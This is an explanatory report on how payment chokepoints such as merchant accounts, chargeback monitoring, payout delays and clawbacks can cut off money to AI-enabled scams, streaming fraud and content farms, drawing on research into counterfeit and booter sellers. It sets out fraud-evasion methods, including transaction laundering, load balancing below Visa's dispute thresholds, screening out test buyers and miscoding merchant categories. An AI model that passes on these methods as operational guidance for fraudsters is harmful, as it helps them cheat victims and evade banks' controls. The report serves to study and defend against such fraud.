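# Payment and monetization controls on AI-generated deception

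## How does AI-generated deception make money, and who handles the money?

Synthetic deception is the practice of misleading people with text, images, audio or video that an AI system has generated or altered. Some of it is motivated by politics or spite, but much of it is a business that has to collect its money through an intermediary, such as a bank that accepts card payments for a fake shop or a video platform that pays a channel its share of advertising income. Payment and monetization controls are the rules under which these intermediaries refuse, delay or take back the money.

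There are four main payment and monetization controls. Payee verification checks the recipient's identity, or checks that a name matches an account, before the money moves. A payout delay is a fixed wait between earning money and receiving it. A clawback cancels or recovers earnings that a platform has already credited or paid. Merchant rules limit what a business may do and still accept cards. They are set by card networks such as Visa and Mastercard, which connect banks, and payment processors add rules of their own.

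All four rely on a payment chokepoint, a point that much of the money must pass through and that few firms control, so a refusal there is hard to get around. None of them requires anyone to recognize AI content. For example, a bank can close a fake shop's account without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote the product descriptions. Whether a chokepoint exists depends on who pays the deceiver, which may be the victim, a platform, an advertiser, or another deceiver buying tools.

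### Victims

A fake shop copies a known brand, advertises on social media, takes orders and ships nothing. On April 19, 2025, Recorded Future, a company that tracks online crime, identified a likely example whose address used the name of the supermarket chain Lidl, according to its report *Brand impersonation, online ads, and malicious merchants*. Shops like this are older than generative AI, but the company's *Market Opportunities and Advanced Strategies* (2025) describes AI tools and criminal services that let operators multiply their sites quickly and pay for advertising campaigns with the proceeds of earlier fraud.

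A victim's card payment to such a shop involves five parties: the cardholder, the issuing bank that provided the card, the card network, the acquiring bank that accepts card payments for the seller, and the merchant, who in this case is the scammer.

1. The cardholder types the card details into the checkout page. The shop can take them because it has a merchant account with an acquiring bank, or with a processor that works with one.
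2. The acquiring bank sends a request over the card network to the issuing bank.
3. The issuing bank looks at the available funds and its own fraud signals, and approves or declines within seconds.
4. Over the next days the issuing bank pays the acquiring bank through the network. The acquiring bank credits the merchant, less fees. It may keep back a reserve, a share of the merchant's revenue that covers later disputes and fines.
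5. No parcel comes, and the cardholder disputes the payment. If the issuing bank reverses it (a chargeback), the money comes out of the acquiring bank, which tries to recover it from the merchant and bears the loss if the merchant has vanished.

The issuing bank can decline a payment, and the network can penalize an acquirer or bar a merchant. The acquiring bank has the most direct power, since it can refuse the merchant's account, demand a larger reserve or close the account. Very few acquiring banks may be involved. In 2011, researchers found that three banks handled nearly all the payments for the spam-advertised goods they studied.

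The scammer therefore has to fool the bank as well as the shopper. Recorded Future's *Purchase Scams* (2026) counts 1,800 merchant accounts behind 2,500 scam sites in the first half of 2026, or about 1.4 sites per account. It also describes operators who hide the real shop behind a fabricated business, which is called transaction laundering. The counts cover only what one company tracked, but they fit the idea that websites are easier to get than merchant accounts.

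Deepfake investment schemes mostly avoid cards. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes "investment clubs" that use AI-generated videos and voices of celebrities or chief executives to vouch for an opportunity. Cryptocurrency versions send the victim to a fake trading platform that displays invented profits, and the operators charge "taxes" and fees when the victim tries to withdraw. Typically the victim moves money from a bank to a cryptocurrency exchange, buys coins there and sends them to an address that the scammer controls. The scammer moves the coins through further addresses and sells them on another exchange or to a broker. This route has no acquiring bank and no chargeback, but the victim's bank could stop the first transfer, the first exchange could block the withdrawal, and the exchange where the scammer sells the coins could freeze them if it learns where they came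 from in time.

Scammers who use cloned voices usually take payment by bank transfer, cash or gift cards. A parent hears what sounds like their child in trouble and sends money at once, often to a money mule, a person who moves illicit money for someone else through their own account. The sending bank can question the transfer, and the receiving bank can freeze the money if the mule has not yet moved it. The FBI counted a little over $5 million in reported losses to these "distress" scams in 2025, compared with the $3.5 billion that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) recorded for impostor scams of every kind.

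What card rules can reach depends heavily on how victims pay. In the FTC's 2025 data, people named credit cards most often as their payment method, but the largest sums went through bank payments, followed by cryptocurrency, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*.

### Platforms

The best-documented case of a platform paying for synthetic material comes from music streaming. Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, uploaded hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs and had bots play them. The indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (US Department of Justice, 2024), alleged that he obtained more than $10 million in royalties between 2017 and 2024. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud conspiracy and, according to Cooke's *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (2026),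 agreed to return $8 million. On October 6, 2026, a federal judge in New York sentenced him to 18 months in prison. The US Department of Justice calls this its first criminal case over AI-assisted streaming fraud (*North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026).

According to the indictment, a streaming service puts a percentage of its revenue into royalty pools. For recordings, it divides the pool in proportion to streams and pays record companies and distributors (the firms that deliver artists' music to the services), which then pay the artists. For compositions, it pays rights organizations, including the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), a nonprofit that collects certain royalties and passes them to songwriters. If a month's pool is P and all tracks together have S streams, a track with s streams earns roughly P × s/S. Fake plays raise both s and S, so the money comes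 out of every other musician's share, while the service pays out about the same total.

In an email to himself in October 2017, Smith calculated a total of 661,440 plays a day from 52 cloud-computing accounts, each with 20 bot listeners playing about 636 songs a day apiece. At half a cent a play, he expected about $1.2 million a year. He needed AI-generated songs to hide the fraud. "I can't run the bots without content," he wrote in 2019. A billion plays of one song would give the fraud away, but spreading them over tens of thousands of songs would leave each with an unremarkable count.

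Several parties could block payments from the pool to Smith. The services could close the bot accounts, the distributors could refuse his uploads, and the rights organizations could withhold his royalties. The MLC withheld royalties after it noticed irregularities in his data, according to Music Business Worldwide's *This US musician allegedly generated $10m using bots*.

Video platforms sell advertising around videos, keep a cut and credit the rest to the channels that drew the views, usually once a month. Since the same company hosts the video, counts the audience and sends the payment, it can act at every step. It can demonetize a channel, which ends the channel's right to earn but often leaves its videos online.

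### Advertisers

On the open web, an ad network connects advertisers with publishers. When a reader opens a page, code on the page requests an advertisement from the network. The network, often with other exchanges and resellers, runs an instant auction, displays the winner's advertisement, charges the winner for the view or click, and credits the publisher with a share. After the month ends, the network deducts earnings from invalid traffic, meaning views and clicks from bots or paid clickers. Some weeks later, it pays the balance into the publisher's bank account if it exceeds a minimum. The economist Benjamin Edelman argued in 2009 that this delay gives the network time to find fraud while it still holds the money.

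A content farm, which publishes large amounts of cheap material mainly for advertising money, needs only this. In 2025 the ad-measurement firm DoubleVerify described a network it named Synthetic Echo, made up of more than 200 sites full of AI-written articles, some with addresses resembling those of ESPN and CBS. The advertisers had probably never heard of the sites. They could exclude them once someone supplied a list, but the ad network is better placed to do so because it approves the publisher, sees the traffic and sends the payment. The publisher's bank sees only a routine transfer from a reputable advertising company.

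Fake shops and investment schemes pay the same companies for advertisements. Advertiser verification, which checks the identity of whoever pays for an advertisement before it runs, therefore belongs among the payment controls.

### Buyers of tools

Some people make money from deception by supplying those who deceive the final victim. In 2025, Recorded Future found criminal services for scam-shop operators on dark web markets. Smith's supplier worked under an ordinary commercial contract. From February 2019, the chief executive of an AI music company agreed to supply him with 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month for the greater of $2,000 or 15% of their streaming revenue. Smith also tried, with less success, to sell his bot streams to other musicians.

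A tool seller with a public website typically takes card payments or sells through an app store, so an acquiring bank, a payment processor or the store can cut off the income. Sellers on dark web markets generally ask for cryptocurrency, so the remaining points of control are the exchanges where buyers get their coins and sellers cash them in.

### What the loss figures count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.877 billion, up 26% from 2024. The FTC's total for the same year was $15.9 billion, up from $12.5 billion. The two totals should not be added together because the FTC's nearly 180 data sources include other government agencies. Scammers have also shifted toward social media, where reported losses have grown eightfold since 2020, according to the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher*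 (2026).

Most fraud victims don't report their losses. *Five Fraud Stats From 2025* (2026) cites an FTC estimate, adjusted for underreporting, that people lost $196 billion in one year, nearly sixteen times the $12.5 billion they reported for 2024. Broader estimates are higher. Recorded Future estimates that consumers lost $442 billion last year, and Fortune's *What a fool I was* (2026), an Associated Press investigation, cites estimates of $500 billion or more annually.

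Almost none of these numbers separate AI from other fraud. The exception is the FBI's "AI related" label, which it did not record in 2023 or 2024, so there is no trend yet. In 2025 the label covered 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, or about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. Investment fraud made up $632 million of those losses. Around 74% of the AI-related losses, $659 million, also involved cryptocurrency, so most of the money in the only official AI figure moved largely outside the card system.

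The 4% is probably too low because it depends on victims knowing that AI was involved, and the FBI thinks many do not. It also barely measures deception that makes money through royalties and advertising, because a songwriter whose monthly payment shrinks slightly has no reason to file a complaint.

### When the operation pays

A simple condition ties the routes together. An operation is worth running while

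(1 − q)R > C + K

where R is the revenue that one account brings in, q the share of it that intermediaries withhold or reclaim, C the cost of making the content and K the cost of obtaining an account able to receive the money. The numbers below are invented. They compare the same operation with hand-made and with AI-made content.

| Invented figures, per account | Hand-made | AI-made |
|---|---|---|
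| Revenue R | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Content cost C | $700 | $20 |
| Account cost K | $200 | $200 |
| Profit with no controls | $600 | $1,280 |
| Profit if deletions double C | −$100 | $1,260 |
| Profit if q = 50% | −$150 | $530 |
| Profit if q = 50% and K = $800 | −$750 | −$70 |
| Value of q at which profit reaches zero | 40% | 85% |

If a platform deletes half of what an operator posts, the operator can post twice as much to keep revenue level. Doing so would make a business built on hand-made content unprofitable, but with AI it costs another $20. As C approaches zero, the condition shrinks to (1 − q)R > K, so profit depends on how much revenue intermediaries withhold and how hard they make it to open another account. This favors payment controls over removing single videos, songs or pages. But cheap content also raises, from 40% to 85%, the share of revenue that intermediaries must withhold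 to make the operation unprofitable, so account controls that were strict enough before may no longer be.

Smith's figures are consistent with this. In June 2019 he put his income at about $110,000 a month. If all of it came from the AI songs, the 15% price would have been $16,500 for at least 1,000 songs, or at most $16.50 each. An account with a distributor seems to have required little from him beyond a false promise, such as his March 2023 promise not to engage in fraudulent streaming. His large expense was the fake audience, which the formula leaves out unless it is included in C. He spent more than $1.3 million of his royalties on debit cards to pay for bot accounts.

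The formula takes K as given, but AI may lower it too, for instance by making forged identity documents cheaper. R varies even more. A content farm or a streaming scheme collects fractions of a cent at a time, so a modest rise in K or q can make an account unprofitable. By contrast, one man in the Associated Press investigation lost $800,000 of his retirement savings to a scammer. No realistic price for a bank account would deter someone who can take that much, so the remaining option is to raise q by stopping the transfer or recovering the money.

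## Did cutting off card payments stop sellers of counterfeits?

Cutting off card payments only partly stopped sellers of counterfeits. In late 2011, one software company's complaints to Visa shut down most of the online trade in pirated software, at least for a time. Similar complaints made business harder and more expensive for illegal online pharmacies, but many kept selling, and sellers of fake luxury goods were still taking Visa cards several years later. Counterfeiters needed merchant accounts, as today's fake shops do, and researchers spent years buying from them to find out which banks received the payments.

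### Three banks

*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) traced spam from the link in the email to the seller's bank. The researchers gathered nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010, visited the sites with automated browsers, and picked out those selling medicines, replica luxury goods and software. The 69,002 domains they found belonged to only 45 affiliate programs. An affiliate program runs the shop pages, takes the payments, arranges delivery, and pays independent spammers a commission, usually 30% to 50% of the sale, for the customers they bring. Many spammers and thousands of domains can therefore rely on one program to collect the money.

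The researchers then attempted 120 purchases with prepaid Visa cards, and 76 reached authorization. Transaction records from their card issuer identified only 13 acquiring banks. Three of them, in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and Saint Kitts and Nevis, served the programs behind more than 95% of the spam, and the Azerbaijani bank alone served more than 60%.

These are shares of email, not of sales. Two pharmacy programs sent nearly half of the spam and both used the Azerbaijani bank, so the result depends heavily on where those two banked. The researchers kept ordering for four more months to see how stable the results were. Many programs changed banks in that time, but the researchers found only one bank they had not already seen.

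One Russian registrar (a company that sells domain names) had registered almost 40% of the domains in the spam, but it wasn't a chokepoint, because a seller who lost it could go to one of about 900 others, and domains cost less than a dollar each in bulk. Web hosting was just as easy to replace. A new merchant account, however, took days or weeks, because the bank, the card network and usually a payment processor all had to approve it. The researchers looked for middlemen who would supply one faster and found none who could do it in under five days. Few banks would knowingly take such customers.

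Losing a merchant account raises the account cost K in the earlier profit condition, and it also raises the withheld share q because the seller can lose the reserve that the bank was holding. Losing a domain adds almost nothing to K.

Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American issuing banks refuse certain online payments to acquiring banks on a blocklist, as they had already done with some gambling payments. A few test purchases could update the list faster than sellers could open accounts elsewhere. Card networks and brand owners instead relied on complaints against individual merchants.

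### From a test purchase to a closed account

*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) describes how the complaints became effective. In June 2011 Visa put online pharmacies in its high-risk class, required banks that signed up new high-risk online merchants to have $100 million in equity capital, listed the sale of counterfeits as an example of an illegal transaction, and raised its fines. Around the same time, brand owners and card networks agreed on a faster way to handle complaints, with White House encouragement. The International AntiCounterfeiting Coalition (IACC), a trade association of brand owners, opened a shared reporting portal in January 2012, according to its *RogueBlock* page.

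An investigator for the brand owner first orders something from the suspect site. The payment record identifies the merchant account and the seller's bank, which the site does not name. The brand owner sends this evidence to the card network, directly or through the IACC, and the network forwards the complaint to the acquiring bank with a warning about fines. The bank can investigate and contest the complaint, according to the security news site Krebs on Security (2012). If it doesn't contest it, it must prevent further sales of the kind or face fines that grow with each violation. The account is usually closed, without any need for a court or the police. Mastercard also passes such complaints to acquiring banks and asks them to confirm or deny the sales and stop them, according to PYMNTS's *iOffer Putting A Dent In The $1.5T Counterfeit Goods Business*.

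Banks generally pass the fines on to the merchant. In June 2012 the manager of a large pharmacy program explained on a Russian-language forum why card payments kept failing. He wrote that since November 2011 Visa had been charging $25,000 for every domain that used a brand name such as Viagra, and that all sizable programs had paid hundreds of thousands of dollars. He had a reason to blame Visa because he was defending himself to spammers whose commissions had shrunk, but other affiliates complained of the same wave of declined payments.

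McCoy and colleagues then tested whether the complaints worked. Over more than two years they attempted 676 orders from 25 pharmacy programs and 15 programs selling pirated software. Of these, 429 succeeded, and 30 banks handled the payments. The researchers also obtained details of about 170 complaints. After a complaint reached the bank, the account stopped appearing in their purchases within 30 days in all but a handful of cases.

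### What sellers did next

Closing an account hurts a seller only if the account is hard to replace. McCoy and colleagues therefore examined later purchases from the same program after an account had gone out of use. They compared 48 accounts that had drawn complaints with 185 that had not and had gone out of use for other reasons, such as too many chargebacks or a bank's concerns.

| Next purchase from the program | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
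|---|---|---|
| Succeeded, same bank | 67 (36%) | 5 (10%) |
| Succeeded, different bank | 84 (45%) | 33 (69%) |
| No further purchase succeeded | 34 (18%) | 10 (21%) |

Complaints clearly drove sellers away from their banks. The gap between 36% and 10% is too large to put down to chance, even though several accounts belonged to the same program and so are not fully independent. But most sellers moved elsewhere, and the share of programs that stopped selling altogether barely differs between the columns.

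The averages combine different results for pharmacies and software. For pharmacies, no further purchase succeeded after 4 of the 32 accounts with complaints (13%), slightly below the 18% for pharmacy accounts without them. For software, the figures were 6 of 16 (38%) with complaints and 8 of 44 (18%) without. The software gap may reflect an effect of complaints, but with so few accounts, a gap at least that large would occur about 11% of the time even if complaints had no effect (Fisher's exact test, one-sided).

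The stronger evidence that the software trade collapsed comes from the sellers. In late November 2011, one program told its affiliates that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. "The sun is setting on the OEM era," a forum member wrote, using the trade's name for pirated software. A week later, someone posted that all the software programs had closed. Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who worked on both studies, told Krebs on Security that the complaints had almost shut down the business.

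Sellers of counterfeit software fared worse than pharmacies because a single large manufacturer went after every program that sold its products, and then after each new account those programs opened. A bank that accepted one of these sellers could expect a complaint almost at once, so even banks that specialized in risky merchants had little to gain. This works by deterring banks rather than by making sellers pay for a new account.

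No one pursued the pharmacies as thoroughly. Their market was larger and more profitable, and they could afford to keep changing banks. PharmCash, a medium-sized program, had one account at the State Bank of Mauritius and another at TBC Bank in Georgia when complaints arrived in mid-November 2011. Within two months both accounts were gone, and PharmCash had a new one at each bank. A second round of complaints seems to have closed those too, and the program moved to the Bank of China and the Agricultural Bank of China. But the moves were expensive. Replying to readers' comments on the Krebs article, Savage said a pharmacy program's net revenue was only 10% to 20% of its gross and that the fees on new merchant accounts had roughly doubled.

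These results have several limitations. One of the Latvian banks that served the software sellers was caught up in a banking crisis in the same month that the complaints began, so complaints were not the only reason those sellers needed new accounts. Brand owners chose whom to complain about, and they may well have picked the most visible programs, which probably had the money and contacts to find another bank. All the purchases used Visa cards. The table leaves out any account that survived a complaint, so it can't show how often complaints failed. The researchers stopped buying in mid-2012, too soon to tell whether the software trade came back.

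The most awkward problem is that some sellers had learned to recognize test buyers. A failed order might mean that the program had no bank, or only that it had spotted the researchers. If complaints made sellers more suspicious, more orders would have failed for the second reason, inflating the right-hand column, which is barely higher than the left.

### Screening, swapping and disguise

The procedure depends on a successful test purchase, so sellers tried to prevent one. Over two years, fourteen pharmacy programs held orders until they had phoned the buyer to confirm the details. Two began asking for scans of the buyer's driver's license and payment card, and one asked for a prescription. Others refused orders from internet addresses or card issuers they associated with earlier test purchases, so McCoy and colleagues had to get cards from several issuers.

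The screening also drove off real customers. An affiliate of a program that demanded photo ID wrote that almost no new customers were completing their orders, and another affiliate said that only about 10% of orders went through. Some programs served only existing customers, although repeat orders made up perhaps 30% of sales. Sellers that screened this strictly lost much of their business even when no one closed their accounts.

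Some sellers responded to complaints by dropping only the brand that complained. Only a brand's owner could file a complaint, because only the owner could know for certain that a site had no permission to sell its goods. Two programs selling pirated software removed the complaining manufacturer's products, kept selling pirated copies of other companies' products, and apparently kept their banks. Pharmacies began listing sildenafil instead of Viagra, although American customers might not recognize the name.

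The rule about who may complain also limits how far this record applies to today's fake shops. Mastercard says some of them send a low-grade counterfeit. When such a shop imitates a known brand, the brand's owner can make a test purchase before many people have lost money. But if the shop has invented its own brand, there is no outside owner to do this, and the bank may learn of the problem only after cheated customers dispute their payments.

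Sellers also disguised what they sold. Every merchant account has a category code, and in 2010 close to 90% of the pharmacy payments that researchers saw carried the right one. After Visa singled out the pharmacy codes as high-risk, almost half of the payments over eight months carried a wrong code, such as cosmetics or groceries, including close to 70% in the last two months. Some programs ran their sales through another company's account. Two used an online wallet provider's account, and a software seller used a Spanish car rental agency's. These arrangements were vulnerable because they broke the card networks' rules regardless of the goods sold, so a brand could still report them after sellers dropped it from their catalogs. Many banks closed such accounts as soon as they found out.

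A few programs gave up on cards and tried Western Union, bank transfers, cash on delivery, PayPal or Bitcoin. By all accounts this went badly. Savage wrote that sales fell to about a tenth of their previous level because American shoppers would not use unfamiliar payment methods to buy ordinary goods.

### Chinese banks and "bullet-proof" processors

Luxury brands later hired Damon McCoy, the lead researcher on the 2012 study, to trace sellers of knock-offs. Michigan Public's *How Major Chinese Banks Help Sell Knock-Offs* (2016) reports that he made more than 300 purchases with Visa cards and traced 97% of them to the Bank of China, the Bank of Communications and the Agricultural Bank of China. The two results cover different trades, since the 2010 spam mostly advertised medicines, but payments were about as concentrated as before and had moved to much bigger banks.

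Closing accounts was less effective there. When brands complained, the banks shut the accounts, but the sellers came back, often with the same web address and at the same bank. Visa's fines ran from $5,000 to $200,000 for repeat offenders, which could worry a small Baltic bank but probably not the Bank of China. McCoy thought Visa could not push these banks much harder because they did a lot of legitimate business and gave it access to a huge market.

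Brand owners also went to court, with little success. The Associated Press' *Chinese banks a haven for Web counterfeits* (2015) reports that Chinese banks do not deny that the accused counterfeiters were customers, but refuse to follow American court orders to freeze the money or disclose account records, saying Chinese law forbids it. Gucci traced $530,000 from counterfeiters in the United States to accounts at the Bank of China, which would not freeze the money for Gucci. According to Chinese court documents, the bank did freeze more than $890,000 of the accused counterfeiters' money to cover its own legal costs.

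The complaint program kept growing. By May 2015 the IACC had helped close more than 4,900 accounts that served 200,000 websites, or about 40 sites per account. That ratio is a good argument for going after accounts rather than sites, but neither number shows how much less the counterfeiters sold. IACC's *RogueBlock Initiative* (2023) adds that terminated sellers go into a database that banks consult, which makes it "extremely difficult" to get a new account. McCoy's experience with the Chinese banks suggests otherwise, at least for the sellers he followed. Taking part cost brand owners $12,500 to $15,500 in 2023, with discounts for those who made their own test purchases. The software campaign worked because it left no gaps, but a small brand may not be able to afford fees that a large software company can easily pay.

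*Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* (McCoy, 2016) describes "rogue payment facilitators" who sell card processing to counterfeit shops and filter out test purchases for them. They combine ordinary anti-fraud software, which blocks suspicious-looking orders, with custom blacklists that they share with one another. At a 2018 conference, McCoy said they are also expert at setting up shell companies and opening merchant accounts in banks, according to *New York University Scientists Trace Cybercrime Banking Networks*, a release from APWG, an industry group that fights online fraud.

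These specialists can spread the cost of shell companies over many shops, and what one learns about a test buyer soon helps the others protect their customers. A shop that opens its own account bears the whole cost of losing it and learns about test buyers by being caught. Shops that use a facilitator pay higher fees, but they no longer need to know anything about banking. The transaction laundering that Recorded Future found behind scam shops in 2026 seems to have developed from the same service. McCoy still regarded payments as the best place to intervene, because accounts remained costly to replace.

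### PayPal and attacks for hire

Some of the most detailed evidence on how a payment cutoff affects a seller's income comes from another illegal trade, the sale of distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops responding. Services known as booters sell these attacks by subscription, typically for $10 to $300. Most of them took PayPal because they earned too little to justify their own card merchant account. Such an account had cost illegal pharmacies and sellers of fake antivirus software $25,000 to $50,000 in capital, fees and potential fines.

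*Stress Testing the Booters* (Karami, Park and McCoy, 2015) monitored 23 booters for about six weeks in the spring of 2014, after which the researchers began reporting the booters' accounts to PayPal. PayPal investigated, froze accounts with the money still in them, and searched for others on its own. Because PayPal ran the accounts, the researchers did not have to persuade an acquiring bank.

The average life of a booter's PayPal account fell from about 8 days to about 3. PayPal was unavailable about 20% of the time before the campaign and 63% of the time during it. Seven of the 23 services closed. The study had no comparison group of booters that PayPal left alone, and it included only booters that had relied on PayPal steadily, which were the most exposed. But the change came within a day or two of the first reports, so coincidence is unlikely.

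The booters that survived adapted much as the pharmacies had. Some sent customers through an intermediate site so that PayPal could not see where they came from, and others made customers open a support ticket before they could pay. Both methods made the accounts harder to find, but the tickets also discouraged people who wanted to buy immediately. Most services also added Bitcoin as a payment option.

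vDOS, a leading booter whose database a hacker copied, earned over $597,000 in two years and launched 915,000 attacks, according to *Booted* by Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, as reported by Krebs on Security (2017). Its monthly revenue peaked at more than $42,000 just before PayPal acted and was a little over $20,000 in the last full month on record. In August 2015, PayPal income was $12,458, or 44%, below its average for the previous five months, and a $6,360 rise in Bitcoin income made up about half of the loss. In September, vDOS took $18,167 through other card processors, but this fell to $1,700 by the following June, probably because the processors kept discovering what they were handling. Monthly attacks fell by about 40% from their recorded peak.

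An anonymous commenter under the article called this reading nonsense. He argued that PayPal had been freezing booters' money for years, so the owners generally received less than half of what customers paid, and $20,000 in Bitcoin could be worth more to them than $40,000 that came mostly through PayPal. He offered no evidence, but the objection has some merit because the revenue figures count what customers paid, not what the owners kept. If he was right, the campaign did little to reduce the owners' profits. It still drove away customers, which led to tens of thousands fewer attacks a month.

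Most vDOS customers who had relied on PayPal left and never came back, even though they could have paid in Bitcoin. Savage had predicted this for ordinary purchases, with two exceptions. People who are frightened, such as ransomware victims, will buy a prepaid voucher they have never heard of, and people who badly want something, such as opioids, will learn whatever payment method the seller accepts. Someone shopping for cheap headphones will generally do neither, so a fake shop that loses its merchant account loses most of its sales. Victims of cloned-voice scams are frightened, so closing one way to pay may only send them to another.

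## Can card networks' rules stop merchants who deceive with AI?

Card networks' rules can stop some merchants who deceive with AI. They work best against a fake shop that defrauds hundreds of customers through a single merchant account, because much of the monitoring depends on cardholders disputing their payments. An operator who spreads sales over many accounts is harder to catch. The rules rarely stop sellers whose customers get what they paid for, such as services that turn photos of real people into fake nudes.

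### Sign-up checks and the list of excluded merchants

The first check comes when a merchant applies for an account. Under Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025), the acquiring bank must verify who the company and its main owners are, confirm that it does legal business in a country the bank may serve, and make sure that its name does not imitate another company's. Many small sellers apply instead through a payment facilitator, a processor that signs up sellers under its own arrangement with an acquiring bank, and it must make the same checks. If a bank neglects them and does not fix the problem within 30 days of notice, Mastercard can fine it up to $100,000 for each further 30 days, with a maximum of $500,000 a year. Under rules that Mastercard phased in during 2026, new merchants must also pass a scan of their website content and a scan for transaction laundering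 before they take a payment, according to Cartis Payments' *The burden is shifting. Do we applaud or condemn Mastercard?*

The bank must also search MATCH, Mastercard's database of merchants whose accounts other banks and processors have closed. Visa has a similar database. According to Shopify's *Fraud and dispute monitoring programs*, a processor that closes an account must add the merchant to MATCH within one business day if any of the listed reasons applies, such as laundering, illegal sales or identity theft. One of the two most common reasons is excessive chargebacks, meaning that in any single month Mastercard chargebacks exceeded 1% of sales and came to at least $5,000. In Shopify's example, a shop with 125 sales and 6 chargebacks worth $6,250 qualifies, even if it later wins the disputes. The entry stays for five years, and new processors often turn the merchant away.

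This is a severe penalty for an honest business. But the list records companies and people by name, address, tax number and website, so checking it only identifies applicants who reuse those details, not an operator with a new shell company and a borrowed identity.

### Counting disputes

Once a merchant is taking payments, the networks count how many go wrong. In 2025 Visa combined its earlier programs into the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program. Visa (2025) calculates a monthly ratio for online and other remote payments:

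ratio = (fraud reports + disputes) ÷ settled payments

A fraud report is a notice from the issuing bank that a payment appears to be fraudulent. A dispute can have any cause, such as a parcel that never arrived. One payment can produce both and count twice. Since April 1, 2026, Visa has classed a merchant in the United States, Canada, the European Union or the Asia-Pacific region as excessive if its ratio is at least 1.5% (previously 2.2%) and its fraud reports and disputes total at least 1,500 in a month.

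Suppose a shop settles 60,000 Visa payments a month, at an average of $50. The figures are invented.

| Month | Fraud reports | Disputes | Total | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 500 | 800 | 1.3% | Under both limits |
| 2 | 500 | 700 | 1,200 | 2.0% | Ratio too high, but total under 1,500, so no action |
| 3 | 700 | 1,100 | 1,800 | 3.0% | Excessive, but no fee for a first breach in 12 months |
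| 4 | 700 | 1,100 | 1,800 | 3.0% | Excessive, fee of $14,400 |

The fee is $8 for each fraud report or dispute, according to Checkout.com's *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*. In month 4 the fees total less than half a percent of the shop's $3 million in sales, so they barely raise the withheld share q in the earlier profit condition. The shop should worry more about losing its account, since Shopify warns that it may restrict merchants who stay in the program for long.

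The minimum of 1,500 protects small businesses from a few unlucky disputes, but fraudulent merchants can also stay below it. If a fake shop takes 5,000 payments a month and one in five leads to a fraud report or dispute, it has 1,000 of them and a ratio of 20%, but Visa does not class it as excessive. Ten such accounts would bring in $2.5 million a month at $50 a sale. Spreading one business's sales over several accounts to stay under the limits is called load balancing.

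Visa partly closes this gap by also measuring fraud reports and disputes across each acquiring bank's whole portfolio. A bank is "above standard" when they reach 0.5% of its payments and "excessive" at 0.7%. A bank that settles 2 million payments a month with 6,000 fraud reports and disputes has a ratio of 0.3%. If it signs up all ten fake shops, its ratio rises to 0.78%, and if it stays there Visa can charge $80,000 a month for those shops alone. But if the operator uses ten banks of that size, each bank's ratio rises only to 0.35%. The portfolio limit therefore lets Visa penalize banks that attract fraudsters, but a careful operator can still avoid it.

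Mastercard's limits are lower. A merchant enters its program with 100 chargebacks in a month, if they equal at least 1.5% of the previous month's sales, and reaches a higher tier at 300 chargebacks and 3%. The fines start at zero and rise over a year and a half to $200,000 a month in the higher tier. A shop that spent six months in that tier would owe $33,000, plus $5 each for some of its chargebacks. These fines push an established business to fix its problems, but they hardly affect someone who plans to abandon the account within weeks. The notice also comes late. If a customer pays in October and disputes the payment in November, the merchant typically gets the notice in December.

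### How an AI-built shop hides its merchant account

AI has mostly made it cheaper to produce what the victim sees. The Mastercard article *How to stop the scammers behind the storefronts* (Hyman, 2026) describes deepfake videos of satisfied customers who do not exist and piles of glowing reviews from a single prompt. Recorded Future cites the security company Proofpoint, which between February and August 2025 detected tens of thousands of malicious web addresses built with Lovable, an AI website builder. Those sites included phishing pages and other frauds, so the number is not a count of fake shops.

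Operators keep the merchant account out of sight through transaction laundering, which works as follows, according to Recorded Future:

1. The operator sets up a shell company with an ordinary-looking website and applies for a merchant account in its name.
2. The bank checks the company and the website on the application, and finds nothing wrong with either.
3. The operator builds the scam sites separately and advertises them on social media.
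4. When a victim pays on a scam site, the payment goes through the shell company's account. The bank sees a sale by the business it approved.
5. The operator rotates accounts among the scam sites, so that no account becomes closely associated with one site, and keeps spare web addresses ready for when a site is taken down.

Many operators also control who can see the scam site. In a 2024 campaign that Recorded Future named ERIAKOS, the fake shops appeared only to people who tapped the advertisement on a phone, so an investigator who typed the address into a desktop browser would find nothing suspicious.

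Shell companies cost money, so operators reuse details to save money. In November 2024 Recorded Future found eight scam sites whose merchant websites shared phone numbers, street addresses and internet addresses with other sites. It used these shared details to find 20 more domains and 11 shell companies. An operator also tends to submit similar account applications around the same date, so a bank that finds one scam account can search its own records for the rest. It cannot search another bank's applications, which again favors operators who use many banks.

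Some operators run subscription traps, in which a small purchase also signs the victim up for recurring charges. The scam site hides these terms, but the operator's shell company states them clearly on its official website. If the victim disputes a charge, the operator can point to that website as proof that the victim agreed.

Mastercard's *Building digital trust by combating scams and fraudulent merchants* (2025) recommends that payment facilitators limit each seller to about three web addresses, because in some large scams a seller had hundreds. Such a limit would disrupt the crudest operations, but the scam sites that Recorded Future tracked in 2026 averaged 1.4 per merchant account, so most of them would probably fit within it.

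### Why the sale looks legitimate

An issuing bank's fraud software mainly looks for signs that someone other than the cardholder is using the card, such as a new device or an odd location. In a purchase scam, the real cardholder enters the correct details and may confirm the payment with a code. The bank usually has no reason to suspect fraud until the customer complains.

Many cheated customers never dispute the payment. Mastercard says that many scam payments are under $100, and victims may write off a loss of that size or be too embarrassed to report it. Some banks may spend more on handling a dispute than the payment was worth. Suppose a shop cheats every customer, but only 1 in 100 disputes the payment and the banks file no separate fraud reports. The shop's ratio of disputes and fraud reports to payments is then 1%, which is below Visa's limit.

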